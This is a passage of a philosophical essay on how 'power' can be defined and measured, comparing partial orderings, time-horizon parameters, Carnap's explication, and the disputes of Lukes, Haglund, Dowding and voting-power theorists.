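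Basteck and Lojkine define "freedom" and "power" exactly, so this conflict shows that two good things can exclude each other, not that either word is ambiguous. When two desirable conditions conflict, one must therefore check whether they are claims about what a word means or wishes about how the world should be. The securing form may be partly a wish, since most people would prefer sure outcomes to uncertain ones whether or not sureness is part of power.

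### Four rival readings

Power may be a single concept with gaps, no more definite than the dominance order, which leaves many pairs unranked. Oberman compares a wealthy person who can't leave the house with a poor person who can go anywhere. To find out whether the two are equal in power or not comparable, we can give the wealthy person slightly more money. If they were equal, the extra money would break the tie. If people still refuse to rank them, there is a gap in the ranking, which would favour this partial reading.

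However, the dominance order leaves too many pairs of situations unranked. It doesn't rank a choice among a thousand drinks above a single drink that isn't on the list, although almost everyone would. A defender could rank one situation above another whenever all acceptable measures do. This would rank the thousand drinks above the single drink and leave the silent and visible machines unranked, but someone must first decide which measures are acceptable.

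Power may be a single concept with a free parameter, needing a time horizon just as "tall" needs a comparison group. "Tall" means the same thing for children and basketball players, but we can't apply it until we know which group we are comparing against. The fork gives more power over one step and the lane gives more over two, so once people say which period they mean, they have nothing left to disagree about. Whose outcomes count and how other people behave may be further parameters.

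It is less clear that the reliability exponent describes part of people's idea of power. To test this, we could ask people how many goals, each with a 50% chance of success, are worth one that is certain. If each person gave much the same answer for drinks, jobs and medical treatment, the exponent would describe something in their idea of power. If the answer changed with the goals, the exponent would only reflect how much the goals matter.

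The list of goals is a bigger problem for this reading. Kreps's theorem shows that a suitable list can reproduce a very wide range of rankings, so if the list can be chosen freely, the claim that power is a single concept excludes very little.

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one, as physicists replaced "warm" with temperature. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, useful for stating general laws and, where possible, simple. The similarity need not be perfect, since biologists' "fish" leaves out whales, which older usage often included. On this view, violating a condition counts against a formula, but the formula can still be worth adopting.

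Shannon's defence of entropy fits this view, because he justified his definition by its consequences, not by the uniqueness theorem. Empowerment is supported by a theorem about reliable communication, and POWER by theorems about what optimal policies tend to do. If researchers stop disputing which formula measures power once they state their purposes, that favours explication. The view still leaves open whether there are several concepts of power. Carnap himself separated two meanings of "probability", the support that evidence gives a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, before he made either exact. Explication also doesn't help when one formula must serve people with different purposes, as in an AI system built to maximise everyone's power.

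People have good reason to dispute what "power" means. The sociologist Steven Lukes holds that every conception of power carries a moral and political viewpoint. Lukes and Haglund argue that one person has more overall power than another if they can bring about more significant outcomes, and that judging significance means judging whose interests are affected and how much. The red car example supports them, because the facts in the table don't determine whether colour matters. A measure therefore needs a list of relevant differences, and people can reasonably disagree about that list.

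Lukes and Haglund also criticise narrow definitions for closing off questions. Dowding ties social power to deliberate attempts to change incentives. Lukes and Haglund reply that investors exercise power when their decisions put strangers out of work, even if they never thought about those strangers. People's wants may also result from someone else's power, as when censorship leads people to want only what the authorities allow. This is an argument for goal independence, because a measure based only on people's current wants would record no loss in such a case.

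The dispute over business owners shows that much of such a disagreement can be about facts. Dowding calls them "systematically lucky" in a capitalist society, because governments that want to be re-elected tend to serve their interests without being asked. Lukes and Haglund call this power, because re-election depends on the economy, which depends on what the owners do in the ordinary course of business. One possible test is what would happen if the owners came to want something else. If governments changed course to suit them, the outcome would depend on the owners' wants even though nobody lobbied. If governments carried on as before, the earlier match between policy and the owners' interests was luck. Both sides could accept that test and still disagree about whether the owners are responsible for the results of influence they don't use on purpose.

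A permanently outvoted minority is a sharper test. Its members have equal votes, so the Banzhaf measure gives them as much power as anyone else, and those who follow Barry can say that they are unlucky but no less powerful. Arash Abizadeh's recursive measure gives them less power, and the Journal of Politics paper *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* defends it partly on the ground that political equality needs an accurate measure of voting power. To see whether the two sides merely use "power" differently, we can ask them to describe the case without the word, stating each voter's chances of casting the deciding vote and of being on the winning side. They should agree on both figures. If that leaves them nothing to argue about, they were using "power" for two different things. If they still argue about which figure matters for equality, they disagree about values, and another definition of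 power won't settle it.
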